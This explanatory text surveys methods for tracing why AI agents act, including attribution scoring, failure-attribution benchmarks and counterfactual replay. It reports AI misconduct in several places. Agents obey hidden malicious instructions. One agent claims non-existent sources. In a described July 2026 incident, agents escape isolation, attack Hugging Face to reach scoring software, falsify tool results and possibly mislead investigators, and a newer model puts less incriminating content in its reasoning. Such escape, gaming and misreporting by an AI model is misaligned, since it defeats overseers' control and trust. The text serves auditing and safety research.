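*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) compares the reasons LLMs give with the reasons people give. In the 1970s, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson found that people often give plausible but inaccurate reasons for their choices. In studies of patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated, the hemisphere that controls language explained actions that the other had started, without access to their cause. These studies show that fluent, sincere explanations can be wrong, but they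 aren't evidence of how often an LLM's are. Tests on models matter more, and they show that models can depend on their written reasoning and that this reasoning can have serious omissions.

The balance may also change with new models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol had and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

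Reasoning written before an action is therefore good evidence of what the agent is about to do, and useful evidence of some of the factors behind it, especially when the task needed several steps of reasoning. It is much weaker evidence that a factor it leaves out had no influence. Step 6 makes it likely that the delay played some part in the refund, but the old cases may also have influenced it, even though step 6 doesn't mention them.

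A plan is evidence of how the model understood the task at the start. If the refund agent had planned only to pass on the carrier's news, an investigator would know to look between the plan and step 7 for what made the agent do something else. The plan can't show what caused the change or whether it was a mistake.

An explanation given afterwards is best treated as a hypothesis, even when it sounds specific. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) asked models how an input would have to change for them to decide differently. The models tended to propose changes so large that they almost guaranteed a different decision, which revealed little about what had mattered. They also didn't spontaneously try to predict their own behaviour, and prompting them to do so didn't help significantly. If the refund agent said that it would have paid without the old cases, the shop would still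 have to remove them and run the agent again to check.

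## Measuring which parts of the history drove an action

The shop could remove the old refund cases and run the agent again, but a long run may contain dozens of items worth testing. As a first step, attribution methods take less computation. They keep the recorded action fixed, change the text before it, and calculate the probability the model assigns to that action each time. The agent doesn't call any tools or pay anyone, because the model only scores the recorded action.

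Qian and colleagues call this task agentic attribution. They look for the parts of the history that led to an action, whether or not the run failed. Their method first scores whole components of the trajectory, then scores the sentences within the highest-scoring components.

### Temporal gain

The method splits the trajectory into an ordered sequence of components C_1, C_2, and so on, each containing one observation or one action. It then shows the components to the model one at a time and calculates the log probability of the recorded final action a_T after each:

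ψ_i = log p(a_T | C_1, …, C_i).

The temporal gain of a component is the change when it arrives:

g_i = ψ_i − ψ_{i−1}.

A gain of g means the component multiplied the probability of the action by e^g. The table applies this to the refund case. The values are invented, and each tool call and its result count as one component to keep the example short.

| Component | ψ_i | Probability of the payment call | Gain g_i |
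|---|---|---|---|
| C_1: instructions and customer's message | −9.0 | 0.01% | – |
| C_2: memory search and old refund cases | −3.5 | 3% | 5.5 |
| C_3: tracking request and carrier's report | −3.2 | 4% | 0.3 |
| C_4: written reasoning | −0.4 | 67% | 2.8 |

The old cases have the largest gain. They made the payment about 245 times more probable, compared with about 16 times for the reasoning. The carrier's report that the parcel was due in two days made little difference, which fits the agent's decision to pay the refund anyway.

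In percentage points, however, the reasoning had the largest effect, raising the probability from 4% to 67%, while the old cases raised it from 0.01% to 3%. Which component counts as the main driver therefore depends on the scale, and the logarithmic scale favours components that turn a nearly impossible action into an unlikely one.

The gain for the reasoning is also misleading because the old cases may have led the model to write that reasoning. ψ_3 is the probability that the model calls the payment tool straight after the carrier's report, without writing any reasoning, not the probability that the agent eventually pays. Suppose the model writes reasoning in favour of a refund in 60% of runs with the old cases and 5% of runs without them, and that such reasoning leads to a refund 67% of the time. If no other reasoning leads to a refund, the old cases raise the chance of a refund from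 about 3% to about 40%. In that case, the method credits the reasoning with a gain of 2.8 even though much of that influence began with the old cases. Measuring the old cases' influence would require letting the model write new reasoning many times, with and without those cases.

The paper also doesn't make clear how it scores the first component. It defines g_i only from the second component onwards, but its list of scores starts with the first. A gain for C_1 would require ψ_0, the log probability of the action with no history, which the paper doesn't define. This matters because the user's request at step 1 got the highest score in two of the paper's cases. The software may have treated the standing instructions as an earlier component, or it may have started from an empty context. With an empty context, the model would assign a very low probability to the customer's order number, so the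 opening message could get an enormous gain just for supplying it.

### Drop and Hold

The second stage scores each sentence s in a high-scoring component. Let K be the history up to and including that component. The method calculates

Drop(s) = log p(a_T | K) − log p(a_T | K without s)

Hold(s) = log p(a_T | s) − log p(a_T | K)

and adds the two. Drop measures how much the action depends on the sentence, and Hold measures how well the sentence supports the action alone. Both measures come from Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, who used them to improve the citations that language models give. As they point out, the term for the full context cancels in the sum, which leaves

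score(s) = log p(a_T | s) − log p(a_T | K without s).

The next table gives invented values for three sentences in the old refund cases. With all the sentences present, the log probability is −3.5, as before.

| Sentence | Log probability without it | Log probability with it alone | Drop | Hold | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Parcel late, full refund given." | −7.5 | −6.0 | 4.0 | −2.5 | 1.5 |
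| "Customer rating: 5 out of 5." | −5.0 | −8.5 | 1.5 | −5.0 | −3.5 |
| "Case closed on 3 March." | −3.5 | −9.0 | 0.0 | −5.5 | −5.5 |

The method uses only the ranking, so a negative score doesn't mean that the sentence discouraged the refund. Hold is often negative because one sentence rarely supports an action as well as the whole context does.

The meaning of "alone" is unclear. Chuang and colleagues keep the user's question in the context when they test a citation, and the table also assumes that the customer's message stays, but the formula in Qian and colleagues' paper contains only the sentence. Taken literally, it measures how likely the model is to write a payment call after reading only "Customer rating: 5 out of 5." That input is so unnatural that the result may reveal little about the refund.

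The sentence scores also ignore everything after the selected component. In the old cases, this excludes the carrier's report and the written reasoning, so the scores apply to an earlier moment than when the agent paid. One advantage is that later text can't mask a sentence's influence by repeating it.

### Eight constructed runs

Qian and colleagues tried the method on eight runs of an agent that used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and used the same model to calculate the scores. They designed seven of the runs themselves and took the eighth from a public benchmark. In four runs the agent behaved normally, and in the other four it did something undesirable, such as obeying a malicious instruction hidden in an email.

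In one run, a family financial assistant was told to be extremely frugal. The user had ignored its advice to look for cheaper options and bought an expensive gaming laptop, then reported that the laptop had helped them earn $800. When the user later asked about a $1,000 ergonomic chair, the assistant recommended it. The method gave its highest component score to the user's report about the laptop, and its highest sentence score to the part about the $800. This suggests that the agent generalised from one success to a quite different purchase.

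In another run, an agent managing a delivery had instructions to change the drop-off point if the risk rose. The user reported a heavy rainstorm, and the agent updated its memory and moved the delivery from the front door to the garage. The memory step scored highest, especially the entries recording heavy rain and high risk. These entries match the agent's instructions, so the decision looks well founded. But the memory step mostly repeated the user's report. As with the reasoning in the refund example, the method gave a high score to a later step for information that had arrived earlier.

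A third run shows how attribution can help check an agent's own account. The user asked the agent to turn a report into a training manual. The agent couldn't find the report, but it claimed to have found "alternative sources" and wrote the manual anyway. The user's request scored highest, particularly its description of the report's findings, which suggests that the agent built the manual from the request.

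In one test, five people marked the sentences they thought most likely contributed to each action. The answer key kept only the sentences that all five had marked. The top-ranked sentence was in the key 94% of the time for Drop and Hold, and 81% of the time for two rival methods, leave-one-out and ContextCite. The exact figures, 0.9375 and 0.8125, equal 15/16 and 13/16, so the lead may rest on two items. The test covered only the sentence stage, because the method had already chosen the components.

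The paper reports a much lower figure, 0.0230, for a gradient-based method. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the figure is an average of ones and zeros, and no such average over fewer than 87 items rounds to 0.0230. The method ran out of memory on long cases, so its average covers fewer items than the others. It also had a perfect score when the test accepted any of its top three sentences.

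Even a correct score would mainly show that the explanations are plausible. The annotators could tell that earning $800 from a laptop was a likely reason to recommend an expensive chair, but not whether the model had relied on it.

### Other ways to assign credit

Leave-one-out removes one item from the full history and measures how far the log probability of the action falls. This is the same calculation as Drop, but it usually covers the whole history. For n items it needs n + 1 evaluations of the model, one with everything present and one for each removal. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) made this more than 300 times faster by reusing earlier computations, testing paragraphs before sentences, and replacing the large model with a smaller one. On one set of questions, scores from an 8-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter model in the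 same family.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses an approach much like LIME's. It makes random versions of the context, each leaving out about half the items, and calculates the probability p of the original response for each version. It then fits a linear model that predicts log(p / (1 − p)) from which items were included, with a penalty that pushes most of the coefficients to zero. Each item's coefficient is its score. In one example, 32 versions were enough for a context of 98 sentences. The method works when only a few items matter and their effects roughly add up.

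ContextCite also uses a better test of faithfulness than agreement with annotators. Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring items and measured how much the response's probability fell. When the input contained hidden malicious instructions, the method ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. These tests used question answering and summarisation rather than long agent runs.

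Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the action's probability is to tiny changes in the vectors that represent each token. One forward and one backward pass through the network can score every token, but this requires access to the model's weights and a lot of memory. These methods also assume that sensitivity to tiny changes predicts the effect of removing a whole passage reasonably well.

The Shapley value behind SHAP is an item's average gain over every ordering of the items. Temporal gain uses only the order in which things happened. This avoids the impossible histories that SHAP relies on, but it makes an item's score depend heavily on what came before it.

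Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for long histories. With 40 items, they need about 1.1 trillion evaluations, while leave-one-out needs 41. *AgentSHAP* (2025) estimates Shapley values from random samples instead, but it scores an agent's tools rather than the parts of its history.

*More Is Not Always Better* (2026) could calculate exact values because it studied only five parts of an agent's design, which makes 32 combinations. On one question-answering benchmark, tool use raised accuracy by 17.7 percentage points on average, while planning lowered it by 2.9. These results can help a developer decide what to include in an agent, but they can't explain any particular action.

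| Method | Evaluations for n items | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal gain | n | An item's influence appears when it arrives |
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 | No other item carries the same information |
| Drop and Hold | 2n | A sentence alone is a meaningful input |
| ContextCite | A fixed number, such as 32 or 64 | Few items matter, and their effects add up |
| Gradients | As few as one forward and one backward pass | Tiny changes predict the effect of removal |
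| Exact Shapley values | 2^n | Every combination of items is meaningful |

### When information appears twice

Agents repeat themselves a great deal. A tool returns a fact, the model restates it in its reasoning, and the harness may later copy it into a summary. Suppose the refund agent's context contains two identical copies of an old refund case, A and B, and an irrelevant note. The log probability of the payment is −9.0 with neither copy and −3.5 with one or both. The methods then give these scores:

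| Method | Copy A | Copy B | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal gain, with A first | 5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drop and Hold | 0 | 0 | −5.5 |
| Shapley values | 2.75 | 2.75 | 0 |
| ContextCite, before the penalty | About 2.75 | About 2.75 | 0 |

Leave-one-out can't distinguish the copies from the irrelevant note, although removing both copies would make the refund very unlikely. Drop and Hold at least ranks the copies above the note, because either copy alone supports the refund. Temporal gain assigns all the credit to whichever copy came first. This choice is reasonable if the second was copied from the first, but arbitrary if the two came from separate sources.

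Experiments show that this problem occurs in practice. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), when steps were removed one at a time from a model's written reasoning on maths problems, at most 8.9% proved necessary in any of the tests. Removing many steps at once could still matter. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) found that redundancy can also distort benchmarks. One existing procedure masks parts of a document to find the source of an answer and discards ambiguous cases. It kept 68% of questions whose key fact appeared once, but only 37% of those whose fact had a copy elsewhere. A benchmark built this way would contain too few of the cases that are hardest for attribution methods.

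In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) argue that an item should not get extra credit for being repeated. Their method scores an item by the information about the output that it adds to the rest of the context. They say that if two people give someone the same directions to a café, the first should get most of the credit. But under their theorem, two exact duplicates both score zero. Repetition therefore can't inflate a score, but the explanation can leave out the real cause.

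Zero scores can also mislead when they are used to infer what the model already knew. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses leave-one-out scores to separate what came from the context from what the model had learned in training. If no item has a positive score, the method attributes everything to the model's own knowledge. If the history contains two copies of an old refund case, both can score zero, and the method could wrongly attribute the refund to an existing inclination in the model. Removing related items as a group would avoid this mistake, but the investigator has to know which items belong together.

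### Tests on more runs

Two benchmarks from 2026 test these methods on far more than eight runs. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* has 1,351 trajectories, each with one component labelled as the main cause of a behaviour. Language models helped write the labels, and people reviewed them. The benchmark compares temporal gain with leave-one-out by how often each method ranks the labelled cause first.

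| Behaviour | Temporal gain | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the user's task | 62% | 37% |
| Unsafe action | 34% | 54% |
| Refusing an unsafe request | 15% | 70% |
| All | 37% | 54% |

Neither method is best for every behaviour, and both do worse when other components separate the cause from the action. For unsafe actions, leave-one-out found 85% of causes that came immediately before the action but only 37% of earlier ones. Many of the steps in between probably repeat or build on the original cause, so removing one item at a time would be less likely to reveal it.

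Liu and colleagues tested several methods on a benchmark of specific audit questions about an agent's action, using three small open models in place of the agent's own model. Temporal gain ranked the right source first for 26%, 0.1% or 7% of questions, depending on the small model. Leave-one-out did so for 32% to 45%, and ContextCite for 37% to 42%. In the test where temporal gain scored 0.1%, it still ranked the right source in the top three for 42% of questions, but something else almost always came first. That may have been the opening component, which would get credit for the whole difference between a real conversation and an empty context.

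Liu and colleagues' own method calculates gradients for the contrast between the recorded action and an alternative, and gives more weight to text related to the audit question. It ranked the right source first for 38% to 57% of questions, using two forward passes and one backward pass instead of the 41 to 64 forward passes the other methods needed. The comparison favours it somewhat because the other methods did not receive the question. Combining all three small models, with a fourth to settle disagreements, raised accuracy to 64%, compared with 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it read the run and answered.

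The combined system was much worse than Claude at tracing where a value in a tool call came from, with 37% accuracy against 68%. In nearly three-quarters of these errors, it chose a later mention of the value. In one run, a tool returned a customer's ZIP code at step 12, and the agent used it again at step 17 before the action in question. The system named step 17 as the origin, which is of little use to an auditor checking whether the ZIP code came from a reliable source.

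These benchmarks are much larger than Qian and colleagues' test, but they too compare scores with labels based on the visible record. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that agreement with such labels can be far from faithfulness. On runs by an open model, some small models were better than the open model itself at finding the labelled sources, even though they were worse at reproducing its actions. If the labels matched what the open model had relied on, one would expect its own probabilities to identify the labelled sources best. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel found a similar gap on question answering, where AttriBoT's shortcuts agreed better with human labels than with the scores of the large model they were meant to approximate.

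### Agents that return only text

Most of these methods need the probability of an action the agent has already taken, but many commercial APIs don't provide it. The shop could instead run the model many times on the same context and count the refunds. That is practical for common actions but not for rare ones. At ψ = −9.0, the model would make a payment call in only about one of every 8,100 runs.

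Using a small open model as a substitute avoids this problem and is fast enough to check many actions. But the scores then only show which parts of the history make the refund more likely for the substitute. The high correlation in the AttriBoT experiment came from models in the same family answering questions about documents, so it gives little assurance that a substitute's scores would hold for a closed agent from another company. If the old refund cases score high with the substitute, the shop has good reason to test them first, but it still needs to test them on the agent it runs.

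## Finding the step where a run went wrong

Attribution traces a known action back to what led to it. But after a failed run, a developer often doesn't know which action to trace. A coding agent may take 100 steps and leave a broken program, and the last step may have little to do with the fault.

### Checking a run against written criteria

One way to look for faults is to give the trace and a written list of criteria to a judge, usually another language model. The judge marks which criteria the run broke. For the refund case, the criteria might include doing what the customer asked and calling tools with valid arguments. The refund breaks the first and meets the second. This check doesn't need an error message, so it can catch a refund that pleased the customer. But it finds only the kinds of fault on its list.

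In February 2026, *From Features to Actions* tried this on two benchmarks. One had 50 airline customer-service tasks, using an agent that ran on OpenAI's o4-mini. The other had 33 web-search tasks, using an agent on GPT-4.1. GPT-5 judged every trace on six criteria. It didn't receive the outcome or the correct answer, so a failure label couldn't lead it to look harder for faults. A trace can still reveal the outcome, for example if the customer complains at the end.

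The paper compares violations with outcomes in two ways. Let f_r = 1 if the judge found a violation of criterion r, and y = 1 if the run succeeded. The prevalence ratio is

P(f_r = 1 | y = 0) / P(f_r = 1 | y = 1),

which shows how much more common the violation was in failed runs than in successful ones. The relative risk is

RR(r) = P(y = 1 | f_r = 1) / P(y = 1 | f_r = 0),

which compares the success rate with and without the violation. An RR below 1 means that runs with the violation succeeded less often. The table gives the airline results.

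| Criterion | Violated in failed runs | Violated in successful runs | Success with violation | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of the task's state | 53% | 19% | 37.5% | 73.5% |
| Following the user's intent | 63% | 42% | 52% | 72% |
| Following a coherent plan | 21% | 13% | 50% | 64% |
| Noticing and recovering from errors | 68% | 68% | 62% | 63% |
| Choosing the right tool | 26% | 29% | 64% | 61% |
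| Calling tools correctly | 32% | 45% | 70% | 57% |

An agent breaks the first criterion when its picture of the task no longer matches the facts, for instance when it treats a cancelled booking as active. This violation was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. The success rate was 37.5% with the violation and 73.5% without it, which is 36 percentage points lower, or 49% lower in relative terms. The paper's abstract gives only the 49%, which is easy to mistake for percentage points.

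### How far to trust the airline result

The abstract also states that these violations reduce the chance of success, but the experiment shows only a correlation. A complicated booking could make an agent more likely both to lose track and to fail for other reasons.

The percentages don't match the paper's totals either. They all correspond to 31 successes and 19 failures (for state tracking, 6 of 31 successes and 10 of 19 failures), but the paper lists 28 successes and 22 failures. This discrepancy probably doesn't overturn the result. If three of the 31 successes were really failures without the state-tracking violation, the violation would still appear in 45% of failures and 21% of successes.

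A bigger concern is that the state-tracking result could be due to chance. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives it a p-value of about 0.03. But if the six criteria were independent and none was related to success, there would be up to a 15% chance of at least one result that strong.

The web tasks don't show the same pattern. The agent succeeded on only two of the 33, and GPT-5 found state-tracking violations in one of those two runs and in 14 of the 31 failures. The paper instead emphasizes choosing the wrong tool, which occurred in 15 failures and neither success, and reports an infinite prevalence ratio for it. But even if these 15 violations were unrelated to success, there would be a 29% chance that neither successful run had one.

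Based on these results, the paper describes airline failures as a slow buildup of small errors and web failures as sudden. That may be right, but the statistics show only whether a violation occurred in a run, not when, so they can't distinguish a slow failure from a sudden one.

The SHAP experiment described earlier explained a regression on these labels, not the agent's own choices. It ranked intent above state tracking, although state tracking had the larger gap in success. One likely reason is that average SHAP scores tend to be higher for violations that split the runs evenly, and GPT-5 found intent violations in exactly half of the runs.

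Criteria are still a practical way to sort through many traces, and a judge can cite the passage behind each violation so that a developer can check it. But a run can violate several criteria at different points, and the developer has to work out which violation made the run go wrong.

### The decisive error

Failure attribution tries to identify the step responsible for a failed run and, in a group, the agent that took it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the task a formal definition. Suppose agent i makes a mistake at step t. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the trajectory τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Now replace the mistaken action with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let the later actions change to fit. Call the new trajectory τ^(i,t). The mistake is a decisive error if

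Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0.

If several mistakes qualify, the decisive error is defined as the earliest one. For example, an agent might misread a travel date at step 3, search for flights on the wrong day at step 5 and book one at step 9. Correcting any of these mistakes could lead to the right booking, so the decisive error is the one at step 3. Identifying it is useful to a developer because it led to the other two.

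The definition is less clear about what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions are adjusted "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would make the first mistake in any failed run decisive, even one the agent later fixed itself, because correcting it and adjusting everything after it would leave no mistakes in the run. Alternatively, the agent could continue by itself after the correction. The correction would then only change the chance of success, and someone would have to rerun the agent to measure the change.

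The definition also assumes that some agent made a mistake. In the earlier €450 refund case, compaction had removed the supervisor's approval rule. The agent acted reasonably on the context it had, and the fault was in the harness. A method that must name an agent and a step would probably name that agent and the payment step.

### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled most of these systems, creating a new team of agents for each task, and their runs had at most 10 steps. The other runs came from Magentic-One, a hand-built system with five agents, and had up to 130 steps.

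Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. They read the logs and judged which mistake had caused the failure, without rerunning anything. The work took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per run. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and sometimes disagreed before they agreed on an answer. Even a perfect method would therefore disagree with some of the labels.

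The first tests used GPT-4o in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read it one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. Reading the whole log was best for naming the agent at fault, at 53.5% on average, while reading step by step was best for finding the exact step, at 14.2%. Random guessing would have found the step in 4% of the long runs and 19% of the short ones. Reading the whole log found it in only about 13% of the short runs.

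The errors partly cancelled out across many runs. All three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the member of Magentic-One that made decisive errors most often. A judge that is usually wrong about the exact step may therefore still help a developer decide which agent to improve.

Those scores are out of date. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models in October 2026. The table shows how often each model correctly identified the agent and the step responsible for the failure.

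| Model | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

This is a large improvement over GPT-4o, which found the right step in at most 9% of long runs with any of the three methods. The percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 in the last column amounts to one run. The comparison also leaves out the newest models, which may do better.

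Missing the exact step matters less if the answer is close. *Who&When* counts an answer five steps away as wrong, although a developer who started reading there would soon find the mistake. Counting answers within five steps as correct raised GPT-4o's accuracy on long runs to 43% when it read the whole log. But in *Who Broke the System?* (2026), many of a 7-billion-parameter model's predictions for the long runs were more than 30 steps from the labelled step.

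Specialised methods improve on simple prompting. *StepFinder* (2026) uses a language model only to turn each step into a vector. A smaller trained model then scores the steps based on abrupt changes, with extra weight on early steps. On Who&When, it was more accurate than methods that prompt a language model to identify the faulty step, and it cost less to run. The extra weight on early steps suits a benchmark that labels the earliest decisive error, but could mislead a developer whose agents tend to fail late.

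*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) models how a mistake spreads from one step to later ones. Its method found the right step more often than the methods it was compared with, on both short and long runs, but it was worse at naming the agent responsible on some of the longest runs. The paper suggests that a method built around one pattern of failure can miss others.

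### What happens inside the judge

Zheng and colleagues also asked why language models do so badly at this task. They gave failed runs to seven small open models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and recorded each model's internal activity at the last token of every step. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on this activity to tell decisive steps from the rest. In each new run, the probe picked the step with the highest score.

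The probes did much better than the models' own answers. For the largest model, Qwen 7B, the best prompt found the right step in 14% of short runs and 7% of long ones, while the probe found it in 48% and 29%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models often encode which step failed but don't give it in their answers.

The researchers then tried to make the models report the decisive step. They found that some attention heads, the parts of a network that select which earlier text to draw on, tended to focus on that step, while others strongly influenced which step number the model wrote. They took a vote among the first group and added the winning step to the output of the second. This raised step accuracy above that of the best prompt for all seven models, on both short and long runs, but sometimes made the models worse at naming the agent.

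The intervention is good evidence that these heads carry useful information. The claim that the models already encode the answer is harder to support, because the probes were trained on labelled failures from the same benchmark and the prompted models weren't. A probe could do fairly well by learning that decisive errors tend to come early, or that the web-browsing agent makes most of them. A fairer comparison would include a classifier given only each step's number and the agent's name, but Zheng and colleagues don't report one. They also don't make clear how they chose which layer's probe to report. Picking the best of dozens after testing on 28 runs would inflate the score.

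Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *ReCast* that internal activity distinguishes decisive steps from others only to a limited extent, and they trained another network to make the difference clearer. The two results are compatible, since a probe that is right about half the time on short runs is far better than chance but still unreliable. Both studies examine the model that reads the log, so they don't show what happened inside the agent that made the mistake.

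### Explaining a group of agents

The definition of a decisive error assumes that agents take turns and that one mistake explains the failure. Neither assumption held in the July 2026 incident mentioned at the start, in which OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation during security tests. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to leave each other messages. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

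The group would probably have found a way to communicate even without the agent that started the message board, because other agents had started a different board five hours earlier. This weakens the case for blaming that agent. The situation resembles the duplicate text in the previous section, where removing one copy changes nothing because the other remains.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, therefore based much of its explanation on conditions that many agents shared. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks can't be solved in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, which led many of them to the message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once, some with enough budget to run for days, so there was time for large joint projects.

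Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning, and they talked with nine researchers. They connected the records by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them. In a random sample of 100 messages, they found the exact action that produced 93 of them and the likely agent behind another six. They estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

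An incomplete record had misled them earlier. Their first 285 or so transcripts covered only about 30% of the activity related to the attack, and they thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared in many messages, was a phase of some joint project. From the fuller set, they learned that it was an agent's name, usually that of an agent that had organised hundreds of others. They also found that some agents had falsified tool results in their own transcripts.

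### Inferring what the agents wanted

The Decoder reported that OpenAI initially said the agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark. METR reached a different conclusion. It had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and label every reason each agent gave.

| Reason found in the agent's transcript | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scoring software or gaining access to it | 97 |
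| Finding solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the software the agent had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When GPT-5.6 Sol had to assign one main reason to each agent, it chose the scoring software for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. METR warns that the two reasons were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might seek records of other runs to learn how the scoring worked.

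The agents' reasoning helps explain this interest in scoring. They had already worked out how to produce correct answers, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check. Someone who saw only the actions might have assumed the agents were still looking for answers, since nothing else would explain why they carried on.

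These labels are still based on the reasons agents wrote down, which may differ from what influenced them. The behaviour of other agents may have mattered more than the written reasons suggest. Only 21 of the 100 mentioned helping others, but more than 90% of the agents established on the board when the attack began soon joined in. One agent noted in its reasoning that the attack was outside its task, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it." Rerunning agents without the board would test this, but OpenAI had deactivated the main model, and METR couldn't query it.

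METR acknowledges that its findings are uncertain, because it didn't have time to check the labels carefully and found GPT-5.6 Sol unreliable in this kind of work. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, which could make the agent's conduct look more innocent than it was. When asked to find agents that had considered alerting a human, it returned 10 cases, but METR judged only three to six of them to be real. About 5% of the agents involved in the incident also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR couldn't rule out that the model had deliberately misled METR's investigators.

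At least 96 transcripts also contained falsified tool results. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to detect. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that any removals important to the conclusions are noted in the report.

The evidence is strongest for what the agents did together, because the messages and transcripts often confirm each other. It is fairly good for the broad conclusion that many agents wanted to learn about the scoring, since this also fits their projects before the attack. The exact shares in the table are much less certain.

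The investigation also does not explain where these motives came from. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of serious incidents to examine how an agent's motives arose from its training and the conditions it ran in. METR's agreement with OpenAI covered the benchmark's role but not the training. The report can therefore suggest why agents trying to pass an impossible test attacked another company, but not why they were willing to go that far.

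## Replaying a run with one thing changed

METR couldn't rerun the agents it investigated. When the model is still available, an investigator can test a suspected cause by counterfactual replay, which restarts the agent from a saved point with one thing changed to see whether its behaviour changes. Unlike attribution methods, which score an action already recorded, a replay has the model generate a new one.

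### One replay, step by step

Suppose the shop suspects that the old refund cases led its agent to refund the customer with the late parcel. An investigator would test this as follows:

1. Restore the agent to the moment after the carrier's report arrived, using the saved context, tools and settings.
2. Decide what will count as the action, for example a refund of any amount.
3. Let the unchanged agent choose its next action many times, and count the refunds.
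4. Replace the old cases with the message "no similar cases found", leave everything else alone, and repeat the same number of times.
5. Compare the two rates.

The investigator has to restart the run before step 6, where the agent wrote its reasoning. If that reasoning stayed in the context, the old cases could still influence the agent through it, even after being removed.

Let A be the set of actions that count as a refund, H_t the original history and H′_t the changed one. The effect of the change is

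Δ = P(a_t ∈ A | H_t) − P(a_t ∈ A | H′_t).

Suppose the agent issues a refund in 18 of 20 unchanged reruns and in 5 of 20 reruns without the old cases. The estimated rates are p = 0.90 and p′ = 0.25, so the estimate of Δ is 0.65, or 65 percentage points. With n reruns of each kind, its standard error is

√[p(1 − p)/n + p′(1 − p′)/n] = √[0.90 × 0.10/20 + 0.25 × 0.75/20] ≈ 0.118.

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 42 to 88 points. This formula is unreliable for samples this small. Newcombe's method works better here and gives 35 to 81 points. By either method, the old cases made a refund much more likely at this point in this run, though the size of the effect is uncertain. They weren't necessary for a refund, since the agent still paid one in a quarter of the reruns without them.

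Rerunning the unchanged agent shows how often it gives a refund. The original run can't show this, because the investigator picked it for containing one. If the unchanged agent pays in only 6 of 20 reruns, the original refund was partly luck, and 5 refunds in 20 reruns without the old cases would suggest that those cases hardly mattered. Comparing those 5 refunds only with the original run would wrongly suggest that removing the cases had prevented most refunds.

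### Choosing what to change

Deleting the old cases would leave a memory search with no result, which the model may never have seen in training, so any change in its behaviour could come from the odd context. Replacing them with a message that the search found nothing is more natural. The investigator can also run a third version, with irrelevant records of about the same length. If refunds fall as much with those records as with the message, the content of the irrelevant records can't be the reason, and the old cases must have been doing something that neither replacement does. If refunds stay common with the irrelevant records, the agent may be reacting to having some records rather than none.

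What the replay tests also depends on the replacement. Removing the cases tests whether the agent would have paid without any precedent. Replacing them with a case in which the agent relayed the carrier's news tests whether it would have followed a different precedent. The second change could have a larger effect because it removes a reason to pay and adds a reason to send a message.

Replays, like leave-one-out scores, can miss a cause when another cause can produce the same result, so the investigator may have to remove every copy of the old cases together. Aghzal and colleagues ran into this problem when they corrupted the list of actions available to a web agent, because in half of its valid steps the agent could recover the value it needed from its earlier actions.

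### How many reruns

Twenty reruns of each kind are enough to detect a large effect but not a small one. When both rates are near 50%, the 95% interval for the difference between them extends about 31 points either side of the estimate. Narrowing that to 10 points either side takes about 190 reruns of each kind. The sampling settings should match those of the original run, since reruns at temperature 0 would mostly repeat one choice and give little idea of how likely the others were.

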